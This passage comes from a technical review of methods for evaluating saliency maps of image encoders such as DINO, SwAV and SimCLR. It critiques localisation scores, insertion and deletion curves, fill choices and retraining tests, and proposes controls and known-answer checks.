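| SimCLR | 0.709 / 0.665 | 0.692 / 0.562 | 0.612 / 0.561 | 0.661 / 0.610 | 0.710 / 0.656 |

In all eight cases, RELAX scores higher than NEM-U on relevance rank but lower on relevance mass. The gradient methods trail on rank, scoring between 0.419 and 0.576, even though Møller and colleagues ran them through Crabbé and van der Schaar's wrapper instead of averaging the coordinates.

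Møller and colleagues expected this kind of split. They chose relevance rank because it suits maps that order the pixels, and relevance mass because it suits masks that select a set of pixels, and they know of no localisation measure that is fair to both. Each method therefore scores better on the measure that favours it. U-RELAX shows how much the form of a map can affect these scores. It is the RELAX map with about half of the pixels set to zero, so it finds no new objects, yet its relevance mass is higher and its relevance rank lower in all eight cases.

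Sparseness does not fully explain NEM-U's lead on relevance mass. For DINO and SimCLR on VOC, U-RELAX maps have lower entropy than NEM-U masks, but NEM-U has higher relevance mass. In the other six cases, NEM-U has the lowest entropy of all the methods. On VOC with the encoder trained with labels, NEM-U's entropy is 9.39, equal to that of a map spread evenly over 24% of the pixels, while RELAX's is 10.63, which corresponds to 82%.

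The RELAX preprint reports a relevance rank of 56.4% on VOC for the encoder trained with labels, while Møller and colleagues report 71.9% for the same method. Most of this gap comes from the swapped headings. With the journal's headings, the VOC score is 70.2%, and the two papers' scores differ by only 1 to 3 points for all three encoders they share. Different samples of pictures could explain the remaining differences.

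On COCO, however, Møller and colleagues' scores for RELAX are 12 to 16 points higher than those reported by its inventors, Wickstrøm and colleagues. The annotations are a more likely cause than the encoders, since both papers took SimCLR and SwAV from the same software library. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* uses boxes for VOC but the objects' outlines for COCO, and Wickstrøm and colleagues mention both kinds without stating which they used for each dataset. If they also used outlines for COCO, their targets were smaller than Møller and colleagues' boxes, which would lower the score of almost any map.

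### DINO's own attention maps

A vision transformer computes attention weights whenever it processes a picture, so mapping them takes almost no extra computation. Møller and colleagues tested whether NEM-U improves on this attention map for DINO.

| Map | Rank, VOC | Rank, COCO | Mass, VOC | Mass, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO's attention | 0.687 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.646 |
| NEM-U | 0.738 | 0.638 | 0.749 | 0.688 |

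NEM-U scores higher than attention on three of the four measures, and attention scores higher on relevance rank for COCO. Attention does better than Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and the simple gradient on all four. U-RELAX does better than attention on all four (0.714, 0.687, 0.726 and 0.669), but it needs thousands of passes through the encoder for each picture. The attention map would be a reasonable choice for finding objects with little compute, but these scores can't show whether the embedding depends on the places with high attention.

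### What people preferred

Wickstrøm and colleagues treat localisation scores as a proxy for human judgement, so they also asked people directly. Thirteen participants, none of them involved in developing RELAX, each saw ten VOC photographs. For each photograph, they picked one of six maps, shown in random order. One map was random noise, included to catch anyone who chose without looking.

| Map | Votes out of 130 |
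|---|---|
| RELAX | 79 |
| U-RELAX | 29 |
| Simple gradient | 9 |
| Guided gradient | 8 |
| Smoothed gradient | 4 |
| Random noise | 1 |

RELAX and U-RELAX together received 83% of the votes. Some participants said they preferred maps that cover an object to maps that trace its edges. For some photographs, participants disagreed with most of the maps and would have drawn a different one, but they had to choose one of those shown. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small and that most participants came from one country and a narrow age group.

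The main problem with the study is the question participants were asked, which a larger study of the same design would not have solved. They had to pick the map that would "agree the most with how you would explain the important content" of the photograph. They could answer without knowing anything about the encoder, and no fact about the encoder would make their answer wrong. Participants could even have preferred maps from an object detector that had no access to the embedding. The study does show that people find RELAX maps easier to accept than gradient maps, which is useful when choosing how to display an explanation.

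### When the correct mask scores zero

The same problem affects every localisation score. If a boat covers 20% of a photograph, water fills the rest, and the encoder's embedding depends only on the water, then a correct mask marks the water. That mask misses in the pointing game and gets 0 for both relevance rank and relevance mass. An even map, which contains no information, gets 0.2 on both, and a mask that wrongly marks the boat gets a perfect score. Some real encoders do depend on backgrounds.

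A defender of localisation can reply that most encoders must depend on objects, since they were trained on photographs of objects and are good at telling them apart. If so, a map that misses the objects is probably wrong, and localisation is a useful proxy for correctness, though not a definition of it.

This reply needs independent evidence that the encoder depends on objects, and that evidence differs between encoders. Møller and colleagues embedded the parts of each picture inside and outside the NEM-U mask and compared both with the full picture. For DINO on VOC, the average similarity is 0.93 for the inside and 0.68 for the outside. Because the masks lie mostly on annotated objects, it looks plausible that DINO depends on objects. For SwAV, the inside gives 0.90 and the outside 0.95. A mask that marked the outside would therefore also show a region sufficient for SwAV, but it would score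 badly on localisation.

The comparison is rough, because the outside part covers 77% of the picture for SwAV and 61% for DINO, and about a quarter of each mask's value lies outside the boxes. A cleaner test would hide everything outside the annotation, then everything inside it, and compare the two similarities. This test needs only two extra passes per picture, but neither the RELAX paper nor the NEM-U paper reports it.

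Methods that localise better don't reliably do better in tests that change the picture and measure the effect, as they should if localisation were a good proxy. In Møller and colleagues' study of a classifier, Integrated Gradients has a higher faithfulness score than RELAX (0.512 against 0.463), although its relevance rank on VOC is much lower (0.567 against 0.719). Faithfulness scores have their own problems, so this doesn't prove that Integrated Gradients is the better method, but one can't infer the order of the methods on one kind of test from their order on the other.

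Comparisons between encoders are ambiguous for a related reason. RELAX maps fit the annotated objects best for the encoder trained with labels, and Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that labels add useful information for these scores. SimCLR's lower localisation scores could mean that it depends more on backgrounds or that RELAX explains it less accurately, and the scores do not separate these two effects.

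### Even maps and centred dots

Even if localisation is accepted as a proxy, its scores need to be compared with those of a map with no information. An even map's relevance mass equals the annotated share of the picture, as do the expected relevance rank of a random pixel ordering and the chance that a random point is a hit. Neither paper reports this share, but the NEM-U trial runs that apparently collapsed to flat masks on COCO suggest it is about 0.44. The evidence for VOC is weaker, but the lowest scores in the trial runs, from 0.46 to 0.49, suggest a similar value.

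NEM-U's relevance mass of 0.64 to 0.70 on COCO is a clear improvement over the baseline of 0.44, and RELAX's 0.54 to 0.59 is a modest one. The gradient methods score between 0.45 and 0.48 for SwAV and SimCLR, so by this measure their maps are barely better than no map.

The baseline also helps identify mistakes. When Wickstrøm and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with Euclidean distance on 100 pictures, the relevance rank on VOC for the encoder trained with labels fell from 72.1% to 34.5%. That is well below what an even map would probably score, and a merely uninformative measure should not do worse than chance. The map may have been inverted. Distance is large when two embeddings differ, so using it as a similarity would give the highest scores to the least important pixels. This would be a simpler explanation than theirs, which is that the direction of an embedding matters more than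 its length.

Always pointing at the centre of the picture is a harder baseline to beat than an even map, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) included this centre baseline in the pointing game. It hit the named class 69.6% of the time on VOC and 27.8% on COCO. One established gradient method did worse on VOC, with 67.5% and 68.6% for two classifiers.

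Those figures are for one class at a time. Pointing at the centre should score higher with merged regions, because a point that hits any object also hits the merged region. The gain should be largest on COCO, where a picture contains many objects and the centre can lie on only a few of them. In the journal version of RELAX, Integrated Gradients with averaged coordinates scores between 48% and 59% on VOC, so pointing at the centre would probably have beaten it for all three encoders.

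The central pixel also gives a baseline for relevance mass. A mask that marks only that pixel has a relevance mass of 1 if the annotation covers it and 0 if it doesn't, so its average relevance mass equals its pointing score. On VOC that would be about 0.70, though merging and any tolerance around the objects would change it somewhat. RELAX scores 0.59 to 0.64 on VOC, and NEM-U scores 0.71 for SimCLR. A one-pixel mask that doesn't depend on the image or the encoder could therefore score higher than RELAX and close to NEM-U, with the lowest possible entropy.

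Relevance rank would expose the dot, because all the pixels outside it tie, but not a blob that fades smoothly from the centre to the edges. Such a blob ranks every pixel and might score well on both measures. A NEM-U generator that had only learned to mark the middle would produce much the same mask.

Difficult pictures can help distinguish masks that locate objects from those that merely favour the centre. On a subset of difficult pictures from VOC, Fong and colleagues found that the score for always choosing the centre fell to 42.4%, while the random masks of Petsiuk and colleagues still scored 75.1% and 78.8% with the two classifiers. The random masks' lead over the centre was about 17 points on the full set and 33 to 36 points on the difficult subset. An equivalent test for embeddings would score masks only on pictures whose annotated objects are small and away from the centre.

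## Checking masks by keeping and removing pixels

A localisation score is computed without running the encoder, so it doesn't directly test whether the embedding depends on the pixels that an explanation marks as important. A more direct test hides those pixels, embeds the altered picture and measures how far the embedding has moved. This test needs no labels, but its result is hard to interpret because almost any damage to a picture moves its embedding.

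### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues used two such tests for classifiers. The deletion test hides pixels from most to least important and records the class probability after each step. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with all pixels hidden and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

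For an embedding, similarity to the original can replace the class probability. Write $x_K$ for the picture with only the pixels in $K$ visible, $T_q$ for the most important fraction $q$ of the pixels, and $\bar T_q$ for the rest. The two curves are

$$\text{insertion}(q)=\cos\big(f(x),f(x_{T_q})\big),\qquad \text{deletion}(q)=\cos\big(f(x),f(x_{\bar T_q})\big)$$

Insertion tests whether the top pixels are sufficient, and deletion tests whether they are necessary. Suppose that in the photograph with two interchangeable birds, each bird covers 10% of the picture, and a blank picture has a similarity of 0.3 to the original. One map ranks the left bird first, then the right bird, then the background. A second map ranks the left bird first, then the background, then the right bird. Both have an insertion area of about 0.94, because the left bird alone restores most of the embedding. Only deletion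 detects that the second map missed a bird. The deletion area is about 0.44 for the first map and 0.91 for the second, because the second map leaves the right bird visible almost to the end.

Møller and colleagues don't use these curves for embeddings. They argue that distances are hard to interpret in a space with so many dimensions, and that the curves are better suited to methods that rank pixels than to methods that select a set of them.

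### Scoring a method on the number it explains

RELAX scores a pixel by the average cosine similarity of the masked pictures that show it. Measuring how cosine similarity changes when the pixels RELAX ranks highest are removed therefore tests it on the quantity it was built to estimate. COCOA has the same advantage when the test uses its own explanation target, the similarity to the corpus minus the similarity to the foil. With random masks on ImageNet photographs and a SimCLR encoder, COCOA has an insertion area of 0.195 on this target, against 0.175 for self-similarity and 0.115 for a random order of pixels. Lin and colleagues call the result a sanity check and concede it is "perhaps unsurprising".

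Such a check can still fail, because Integrated Gradients scores each pixel separately, and these scores don't necessarily predict what happens when a thousand pixels are removed together. A failure would show that they don't. Passing shows that the map describes how one particular number responds to hiding pixels, but not that this number was the right one to explain.

The circularity also penalizes methods that explain something else. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues took small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and asked which pixels made each one resemble a class it did not belong to. With random masks, COCOA had an insertion area of 0.107, compared with 0.070 for a random order and 0.039 for self-similarity. Self-similarity did worse than chance because it first restores the features of, for example, a dog, which make the picture look less like a cat. Its map may still have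 been a good explanation of what self-similarity measures.

### The label-free removal test

Crabbé and van der Schaar's wrapper explains the inner product, but they test it with a different measure, the Euclidean distance between the embeddings before and after hiding pixels. Crabbé and van der Schaar call this distance the latent shift. They tested three encoders, each with its own fill:

- A denoising autoencoder for handwritten digits, which compresses each picture to four numbers. The fill was black.
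- An autoencoder for recordings of single heartbeats, trained on 2,919 normal heartbeats and tested on abnormal ones. The fill was the average normal heartbeat.
- A SimCLR encoder for CIFAR-10 photographs. The fill was a blurred copy of the same photograph.

In all three cases, the shift rose steeply as the first few features were hidden and more slowly after that. It was clearly larger than the shift from hiding random features. Integrated Gradients produced the largest shifts for every encoder.

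The change of measure removes only part of the circularity. Write $x'$ for the altered picture. Expanding the square gives

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2=\|f(x)\|^2+\|f(x')\|^2-2\,g_x(x')$$

The explanation target $g_x$ is the last term. If hiding pixels leaves the embedding's length unchanged, the latent shift depends only on $g_x$, and the test is as circular as before. The latent shift and $g_x$ disagree only when the length changes. In the earlier example with embedding (3, 1), hiding patch A shifts the embedding by 1.58, hiding B by 1 and hiding C by 3.16. The latent shift therefore ranks C first, although C's inner-product score is negative.

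Integrated Gradients may also succeed partly because of the fill. Its score for a pixel contains the factor $x_i-\bar x_i$, the difference between the pixel and the baseline, and the test replaces hidden pixels with that same baseline. A pixel that already equals the fill scores zero, so Integrated Gradients never selects a pixel that removal would leave unchanged. The simple gradient has no such factor.

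This matters most for the digits, where most of the picture is already black. Hiding a random pixel with black usually changes nothing, so the random order is a very weak comparison. A map that ranked pixels by brightness, without using the encoder, would also do better than the random order. The blurred photographs are a better test in this respect, although Integrated Gradients is still biased towards the pixels that blurring changes most.

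### A separate classifier as judge

Lin and colleagues partly avoid the circularity by scoring the explanations with a classifier. They hide or restore pixels, embed the result and pass the embedding to a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder. The score is the probability the classifier gives to the class it most often assigns to the corpus pictures. They average the results over 250 pictures from ImageNet and 250 from CIFAR-10, and repeat each experiment five times. The CIFAR-10 encoder is SimSiam, another network trained on pairs of views.

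The table covers pictures that belong to the same class as the corpus. The last column, insertion minus deletion, is added here.

| Pictures | Map | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Integrated Gradients, self-similarity | 0.362 | 0.136 | 0.226 |
| ImageNet | Integrated Gradients, COCOA | 0.422 | 0.119 | 0.303 |
| ImageNet | Random masks, self-similarity | 0.396 | 0.160 | 0.236 |
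| ImageNet | Random masks, COCOA | 0.456 | 0.126 | 0.330 |
| ImageNet | Random order of pixels | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients, self-similarity | 0.403 | 0.249 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients, COCOA | 0.386 | 0.230 | 0.156 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random masks, self-similarity | 0.630 | 0.283 | 0.347 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random masks, COCOA | 0.663 | 0.256 | 0.407 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random order of pixels | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.000 |

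COCOA wins every comparison except insertion with Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, where it scores 0.386 against 0.403. It wins the deletion test for the same maps, so the two methods are practically tied there. The insertion result also reversed when Lin and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with inner products, with COCOA winning by 0.379 to 0.343.

This only partly avoids the problem, because the classifier uses the same embedding and predicts the class from which Lin and colleagues drew the corpus. The corpus therefore gives COCOA a strong hint about the class being tested, which self-similarity doesn't get. Self-similarity may score worse because it marks pixels that affect parts of the embedding the classifier doesn't use, even though those pixels belong in an explanation of the whole embedding.

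A third experiment, on normal and abnormal X-rays, has the same problem in a stronger form, because the classifier that scores the masks is the final layer of the network under study, trained together with the rest. COCOA with Integrated Gradients had an insertion area of 0.807, while self-similarity had 0.631, barely above the 0.624 of a random order. This is a good reason to use COCOA to find out what makes an X-ray look abnormal, but only weak evidence that the self-similarity map describes the embedding badly.

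### What an uninformed map scores

Hiding pixels in random order scatters the hidden pixels over the picture, whereas most explanations hide connected patches. The encoder may respond very differently to the two. Lin and colleagues computed COCOA maps from untrained networks with random weights and put these maps through the same tests. They did this for another purpose, but their data show how much the difference between patches and scattered pixels can matter.

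On ImageNet, the maps from random networks had insertion areas of 0.321, compared with 0.269 for a random order. Their deletion areas were also higher, which is worse, at 0.315 to 0.322 compared with 0.268. Both areas were higher probably because missing patches damage a photograph less than scattered missing pixels do. The effect was larger with random masks on CIFAR-10, where the areas were 0.455 for insertion and 0.433 for deletion, compared with 0.329 for both with a random order. Integrated Gradients did not show the effect on CIFAR-10, perhaps because its maps from random networks are too noisy to form patches.

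Using a random pixel order as the baseline tends to make a smooth map look better in the insertion test and worse in the deletion test. On CIFAR-10, COCOA with random masks scores 0.334 higher than the random order on insertion, but only 0.208 higher than an equally smooth map from a random network.

Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area removes most of this bias. If a ranking has nothing to do with the picture, its reverse is just as good, so both tests give the encoder the same kinds of damaged picture and the two areas should be nearly equal. For the random networks, they differ by at most 0.006 on ImageNet and 0.022 on CIFAR-10. A ranking that favours the centre could still get a positive difference, because the centre of a photograph tends to matter more than the edge.

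### Keeping and discarding the NEM-U mask

Møller and colleagues embed the part of a picture that a mask keeps and the part it discards, which amounts to measuring one point on the insertion curve and one on the deletion curve.

The table gives the cosine similarity of each part to the original picture, the mean mask value and, for comparison, the similarity after hiding a random half of the pixels. The third column, calculated from the published entropies, is the share of the picture that a perfectly even mask with the same entropy would cover.

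| Encoder and pictures | Mean mask value | Equivalent even area | Kept part | Discarded part | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 with labels, VOC | 0.25 | 24% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| ResNet50 with labels, COCO | 0.28 | 30% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| DINO, VOC | 0.39 | 50% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| DINO, COCO | 0.33 | 38% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| SwAV, VOC | 0.23 | 36% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
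| SwAV, COCO | 0.14 | 29% | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| SimCLR, VOC | 0.21 | 44% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| SimCLR, COCO | 0.06 | 23% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

DINO's masks clearly separate the kept part from the discarded part on both picture sets. SwAV's and SimCLR's masks fail to do this, because the discarded part resembles the original more closely than the kept part does.

NEM-U's training maximises the similarity between the kept part and the original, so this similarity is partly circular evidence, though it does show that the generator works on pictures it hasn't seen. The training loss doesn't include the similarity between the discarded part and the original, which makes that similarity more independent evidence.

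A high value for the discarded part doesn't necessarily mean the mask is wrong, because an animal and its surroundings may be as interchangeable for SwAV as the two birds are.

The size of the discarded part is another possible cause, especially for SimCLR on COCO, where the discarded part has 94% of the total brightness. Most regions of that size would probably be sufficient. It would be fairer to compare the kept region with an equally large region from the discarded part.

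The masks may also fail to separate the kept and discarded parts cleanly. A pixel with a mask value of 0.3 appears at 30% brightness in the kept part and at 70% in the discarded part, and the table suggests that many pixels are split this way. If a mask had a single value inside one region and zero elsewhere, dividing its mean by the equivalent even area would give that value. The result is close to 1 for the encoder trained with labels and about 0.8 to 0.9 for DINO, but only 0.5 to 0.6 for SwAV and about 0.26 for SimCLR on COCO.

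The encoders with the dimmest masks are thus the ones whose discarded parts look most like the original. With SimCLR on COCO, the discarded part might show the marked region at three quarters of its brightness, which would hardly change the embedding if the encoder tolerates changes in brightness. This estimate is rough, because a mask with a small bright core and faint surroundings would produce similar figures, and averaging over pictures makes them less precise. Rounding every mask value to 0 or 1 before the test would settle this without retraining. Until someone does so, the reversal for SwAV and SimCLR is poor evidence that these encoders depend on backgrounds.

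Keeping a random half of the pixels doesn't help much in judging the masks, because it leaves every object in place with half its pixels and covers the picture with static. SwAV's similarity of 0.78 here shows how sensitive the encoder is to static, not how it would embed half a photograph.

### Dividing similarity by mask size

Møller and colleagues combine fidelity and economy in one score by dividing the similarity of the kept part by the mean mask value. In their results, NEM-U comes first in four of eight cases, second in three and third in one, although they write that it always comes first or second. It comes third for DINO on VOC, where it scores 2.38, behind U-RELAX at 4.35 and a binary mask of the pixels with below-average RELAX uncertainty at 2.48.

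The bigger problem is that the score divides similarity by mask size. If the picture is left untouched, similarity and mask size are both 1, so a perfect reproduction scores 1. Hiding a random half of the pixels scores 1.36 to 1.57, although it ruins the embedding. If a mask that keeps 10% of a picture gives a similarity of 0.6, it scores 6, and doubling its size to reach a similarity of 1 would lower the score to 5.

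NEM-U gets the highest score in the study, about 14, for SimCLR on COCO, where its masks have a mean value of 0.06 and a similarity of 0.82. U-RELAX scores 4.06 in the same case. Judged by score alone, NEM-U would seem more than three times as good, but U-RELAX's masks preserve the embedding slightly better, with a similarity of 0.84.

The score sets no lower limit on mask area. A blank picture usually has some positive similarity to the original, so a mask that keeps a single pixel could score in the thousands. Dimming the whole picture can also raise the score. If a uniform mask of 0.2 gave a similarity of 0.95, it would score 4.75, more than any method achieved on VOC, without locating anything. Comparing methods at the same area avoids the problem. Where the best area isn't known in advance, plotting similarity against area shows the trade-off without fixing how much weight each gets.

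### Controls and a zero point

A better control than random pixels is a mask borrowed from another photograph, which has the same typical size, smooth outline and tendency to cover the centre, but does not depend on the picture being tested. For each picture, one would round the masks to 0 or 1, choosing the cut-off so that the areas match exactly, then embed the parts kept and discarded by the picture's own mask and by, say, twenty borrowed ones. If SwAV's kept part scores 0.90 and the borrowed masks average 0.88, the picture's own mask adds almost no information about which parts of that picture matter, whereas it adds a lot if they average 0.60. Twenty borrowed masks require 40 extra passes through the encoder per picture, which is few compared with the 3,000 that RELAX needs.

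The similarities also need a zero point, because a cosine of 0.68 means nothing until one knows the typical cosine between unrelated pictures. Many convolutional encoders end in a step that sets negative values to zero. As Wickstrøm and colleagues note, all similarities then lie between 0 and 1. In practice they can sit far above 0. Suppose each coordinate has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and varies independently between pictures. For long embeddings, the cosine between two unrelated pictures is then approximately

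$$s_0\approx\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

Two pictures with nothing in common have a similarity of 0.5 if $\sigma$ equals $\mu$, and 0.8 if $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$. If an encoder's coordinates can be negative, the similarity of such pictures may be near 0.

One can measure the similarity $s_0$ between random pairs of pictures and rescale any similarity $s$ to $(s-s_0)/(1-s_0)$, which is 0 for an unrelated picture and 1 for an identical one. Suppose $s_0$ were 0.1 for DINO and 0.6 for SwAV (both invented values). DINO's 0.93 and 0.68 on VOC would become 0.92 and 0.64, while SwAV's 0.90 and 0.95 would become 0.75 and 0.88. The two encoders' similarities for the kept parts, nearly equal before rescaling, would then differ clearly. None of the papers on RELAX, NEM-U, COCOA or the label-free wrapper reports the similarity between unrelated pictures. The similarity of a completely hidden picture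 to the original would also be useful, because every deletion curve ends at that value.

### Monotonicity

Another test, which Nguyen and Martínez proposed for classifiers in 2020, checks whether more important pixels have larger effects. It changes pixels, measures how uncertain the class probability becomes, and correlates this uncertainty with the absolute importance scores. The correlation is called monotonicity, and higher is better.

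Wickstrøm and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and repeated it three times. RELAX scored 0.183 for the encoder trained with labels, 0.202 for SimCLR and 0.213 for SwAV, while the gradient maps scored between 0.128 and 0.154. But the classifier in the test was AlexNet, an older network unrelated to the three encoders, so the test measures AlexNet's response rather than that of the encoder each map explains.

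A map could describe SwAV perfectly and still fail because AlexNet depends on other pixels. The higher score for SwAV than for the encoder trained with labels means only that SwAV's maps better predict which pixels AlexNet is sensitive to. Used this way, monotonicity is closer to a localisation score that uses AlexNet's sensitivity instead of human annotations.

Møller and colleagues corrected this by explaining the embedding in a ResNet50 classifier's last layer before the class outputs, then treating the map as if it explained the same classifier's output. They trained a NEM-U generator on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested on another 1,000. NEM-U scored 0.568, Integrated Gradients 0.512, Gradient SHAP 0.505, RELAX 0.463, U-RELAX 0.441 and the simple gradient 0.400.

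The two studies also disagree about U-RELAX. For the encoder trained with labels, removing the uncertain pixels raised RELAX's score from 0.183 to 0.236 when AlexNet was used for scoring, but lowered it from 0.463 to 0.441 when the classifier being explained was used instead. The second result deserves more weight because it tests the network being explained, although the difference is small and Møller and colleagues give no margin of error. Their test still measures the class output and not the embedding, so it gives no direct evidence about DINO, SwAV or SimCLR, which have no class output.

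NEM-U's first place is a little surprising, since its masks aren't meant to rank pixels. It may have come first because the classifier's response has roughly two levels, strong on the object and weak elsewhere. A mask with two levels would then correlate well with the response, even if the mask ordered the pixels within the object at random.

### How the fill changes the result

All these tests replace the hidden pixels with something else, and the encoder responds to the replacement as well. Suppose an encoder ignores the sky in a photograph. If we replace the sky with coloured noise, the embedding may still change a lot because the encoder reacts to the noise, and we would wrongly conclude that the sky is necessary. A single measurement can't separate the effect of removing the original pixels from the effect of adding unfamiliar ones.

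Different fills fail in different ways:

- Black hides a dark region badly, because the region hardly changes. It also draws sharp edges around whatever stays visible.
- Noise removes the original content thoroughly but adds a texture that rarely occurs in photographs.
- Blur looks more natural but keeps the broad colours, so an encoder that depends on a blue background may seem not to need it.
- The average heartbeat in Crabbé and van der Schaar's test is a plausible signal in itself, and it makes the question more specific. The test asks which parts distinguish an abnormal beat from a normal one.

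Even "replacing with zeros" is ambiguous. Many encoders expect images with the average colour already subtracted. If the mask multiplies the image after that step, zero means the average colour, a dull grey, rather than black.

Wickstrøm and colleagues compared filling removed pixels with zeros and filling them with noise whose mean and spread matched the training pictures. They computed three localisation scores under each fill, for three encoders on two picture sets. Of the 18 results, 14 changed by less than one percentage point, and the largest change was 3.0 points, for SimCLR. This evidence supports the claim that RELAX maps overlap with annotated objects to about the same degree under both fills, but not their broader conclusion that unnatural pictures did not affect the explanations. The maps could still differ elsewhere, and both could contain the same error.

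For NEM-U the fill matters much more. Each cell shows relevance mass on VOC, then on COCO.

| Encoder | Zeros | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 with labels | 0.823 / 0.697 | 0.503 / 0.651 |
| DINO | 0.749 / 0.688 | 0.709 / 0.495 |
| SwAV | 0.736 / 0.641 | 0.802 / 0.571 |
| SimCLR | 0.710 / 0.656 | 0.751 / 0.648 |

RELAX's masks don't depend on the fill, so if noise lowers every similarity by about the same amount, the ranking of the pixels stays the same. But NEM-U's generator learns from the encoder's response to the fill, so the fill affects the masks it produces.

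Noise also changes the balance between similarity and mask size in NEM-U's loss, and Møller and colleagues chose their loss weights for filling removed pixels with zeros. The lowest scores with noise, 0.503 and 0.495, are not far above what flat masks would probably get. Training may have collapsed in those cases, and different weights might have prevented it. The experiment therefore can't show which fill gives more faithful masks.

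Lin and colleagues use the same blurred copy of the photograph to compute their maps and to test them. This is consistent, but mistakes caused by blur can pass the test unnoticed. Computing a map with one fill and testing it with another would be stricter. A result that holds for zeros, noise and blur is less likely to be caused by any one of them. Borrowed masks also help, because they add the same fill to the picture in similar amounts and shapes.

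Vision transformers such as DINO can be tested without a fill. They cut the picture into patches and process them as a sequence, together with their positions, so the hidden patches can be left out of the sequence instead of painted over. This adds nothing strange to the picture, although a sequence with gaps may be unfamiliar to an encoder trained only on complete crops. Møller and colleagues did not try this with DINO. The method doesn't work for convolutional networks such as ResNet50, because they need a value for every pixel.

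### Retraining on the damaged pictures

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019 to address the problem that pictures with pixels removed differ from those a network was trained on. The test removes the most important pixels from every picture in the training set, trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures how much worse it performs. Because the new network is trained on pictures that contain the fill, worse performance should reflect missing information rather than unfamiliar input.

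Crabbé and van der Schaar applied ROAR to their autoencoder for handwritten digits. Removing the pixels chosen by the label-free methods raised the retrained autoencoder's test loss more than removing random pixels did. As in their first test, random pixels are a weak comparison because most were already black.

ROAR has a more basic problem for embeddings because it replaces the encoder. Two separately trained encoders can place the same pictures quite differently, so their embeddings can't be compared directly. The test has to use the training loss instead, which also involves the decoder. It then measures whether the removed pixels held information that a new autoencoder can't recover from the rest. If the original encoder recognises a bird by its beak, and a new one can get the same information from the feet, removing every beak would barely raise the loss. ROAR would count the beak as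 unimportant, even though the original embedding depends on it.

The positions of the removed pixels can also reveal information, as they can with trained mask generators. If a method blackens the centre of each pen stroke, the remaining outline may still show which digit it was. Each method also needs a new network for every number of removed pixels, so testing five methods at five removal levels takes 25 training runs. That is easy for an autoencoder that produces four numbers but takes a lot of compute for an encoder like DINO.

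## Checking explanations where the right answer is known

Hiding pixels and retraining have the same weakness: nobody knows what the correct map for a trained encoder looks like. A researcher can avoid this problem by building an encoder whose formula shows which pixels it reads, or by changing an encoder in a way that must change the correct map.

### An encoder built by hand

Take a picture of four pixels and an encoder that outputs two numbers:

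$$f(x)=(2x_1+x_3,\;4x_2-3x_3)$$

The embedding depends on pixels 1, 2 and 3 but not on pixel 4. If every pixel has the value 1, the embedding is (3, 1). The table shows the results of three methods for this picture when the fill is black (zero). The similarity of a completely black picture is defined as 0.

| Pixel | Label-free Integrated Gradients | Similarity after hiding it | RELAX score |
|---|---|---|---|
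| 1 | 6 | 0.894 | 0.776 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.447 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.585 |
| 4 (not read) | 0 | 1 | 0.539 |

All three methods treat pixel 4 correctly. RELAX gives it 0.539, the average similarity over all masks, which is the correct score for an irrelevant pixel. But Integrated Gradients also gives pixel 3 a score of zero, although hiding it turns the embedding by 45 degrees. On a real encoder, no one could tell this zero from a correct one. The score is zero because pixel 3 moves the embedding at right angles to (3, 1), so its contributions cancel.

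A mask that keeps a sufficient region should be judged more leniently. With NEM-U's loss weights and without its third term, the best binary mask keeps only pixel 1, which gives a similarity of 0.949. Leaving out pixels 2 and 3 is not an error for such a mask, but including pixel 4 would be. If the mask can also take values between zero and one, dimming again gives a lower loss, and a mask of 0.01 everywhere lowers it further.

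Linear models also make errors in formulas easier to find. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) derives the Integrated Gradients scores of the model $w\cdot x$ as $(x-\bar x)\odot w/2$. These add up to half of what completeness requires. The gradient is $w$ everywhere along the path, so the factor of ½ shouldn't be there. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's experiments, but the same mistake in software would be easy to miss in an explanation of a photograph.

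A more realistic test than the four-pixel example is to black out the left half of every picture before it enters a trained encoder, and to treat the two steps together as a new encoder. The right half still goes through a real network. Since the left half can't affect the embedding, a correct map shows nothing there, apart from some blur near the border for RELAX, whose mask cells are about 37 pixels wide.

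### Planting a cue

A planted cue tests for the opposite error, where an explanation misses something the encoder uses. Suppose a researcher stamps a small coloured mark on every training picture, with the same colour in both views of a picture and different colours for different pictures. The colour helps identify which views belong together, so training on pairs encourages the encoder to use it.

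Even if using the mark would help the encoder in training, the encoder may not use it. The researcher has to check by swapping the mark for one from another picture and measuring how far the embedding moves, then comparing that with the effect of an equally large change elsewhere in the picture. Swapping is better than painting the mark over in grey, because the encoder has seen every colour of mark in training but never a grey patch in its place. If the swap lowers the similarity to the original embedding to 0.6 and the change elsewhere lowers it only to 0.98 (invented numbers), the mask should highlight the mark.

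A second encoder makes the test stricter. It is trained on the same pictures, but the marks in the two views of each picture have unrelated colours, so they don't help the encoder match the views. If the same intervention confirms that this encoder ignores the mark, its masks should leave the mark out. A method that highlights the mark for both encoders is responding to how conspicuous the mark is.

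*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses a similar design for classifiers. The pictures contain both a digit and a shape, and one network is trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. The same picture therefore has a different right answer for each network, and the maps highlighted whichever object determined the label.

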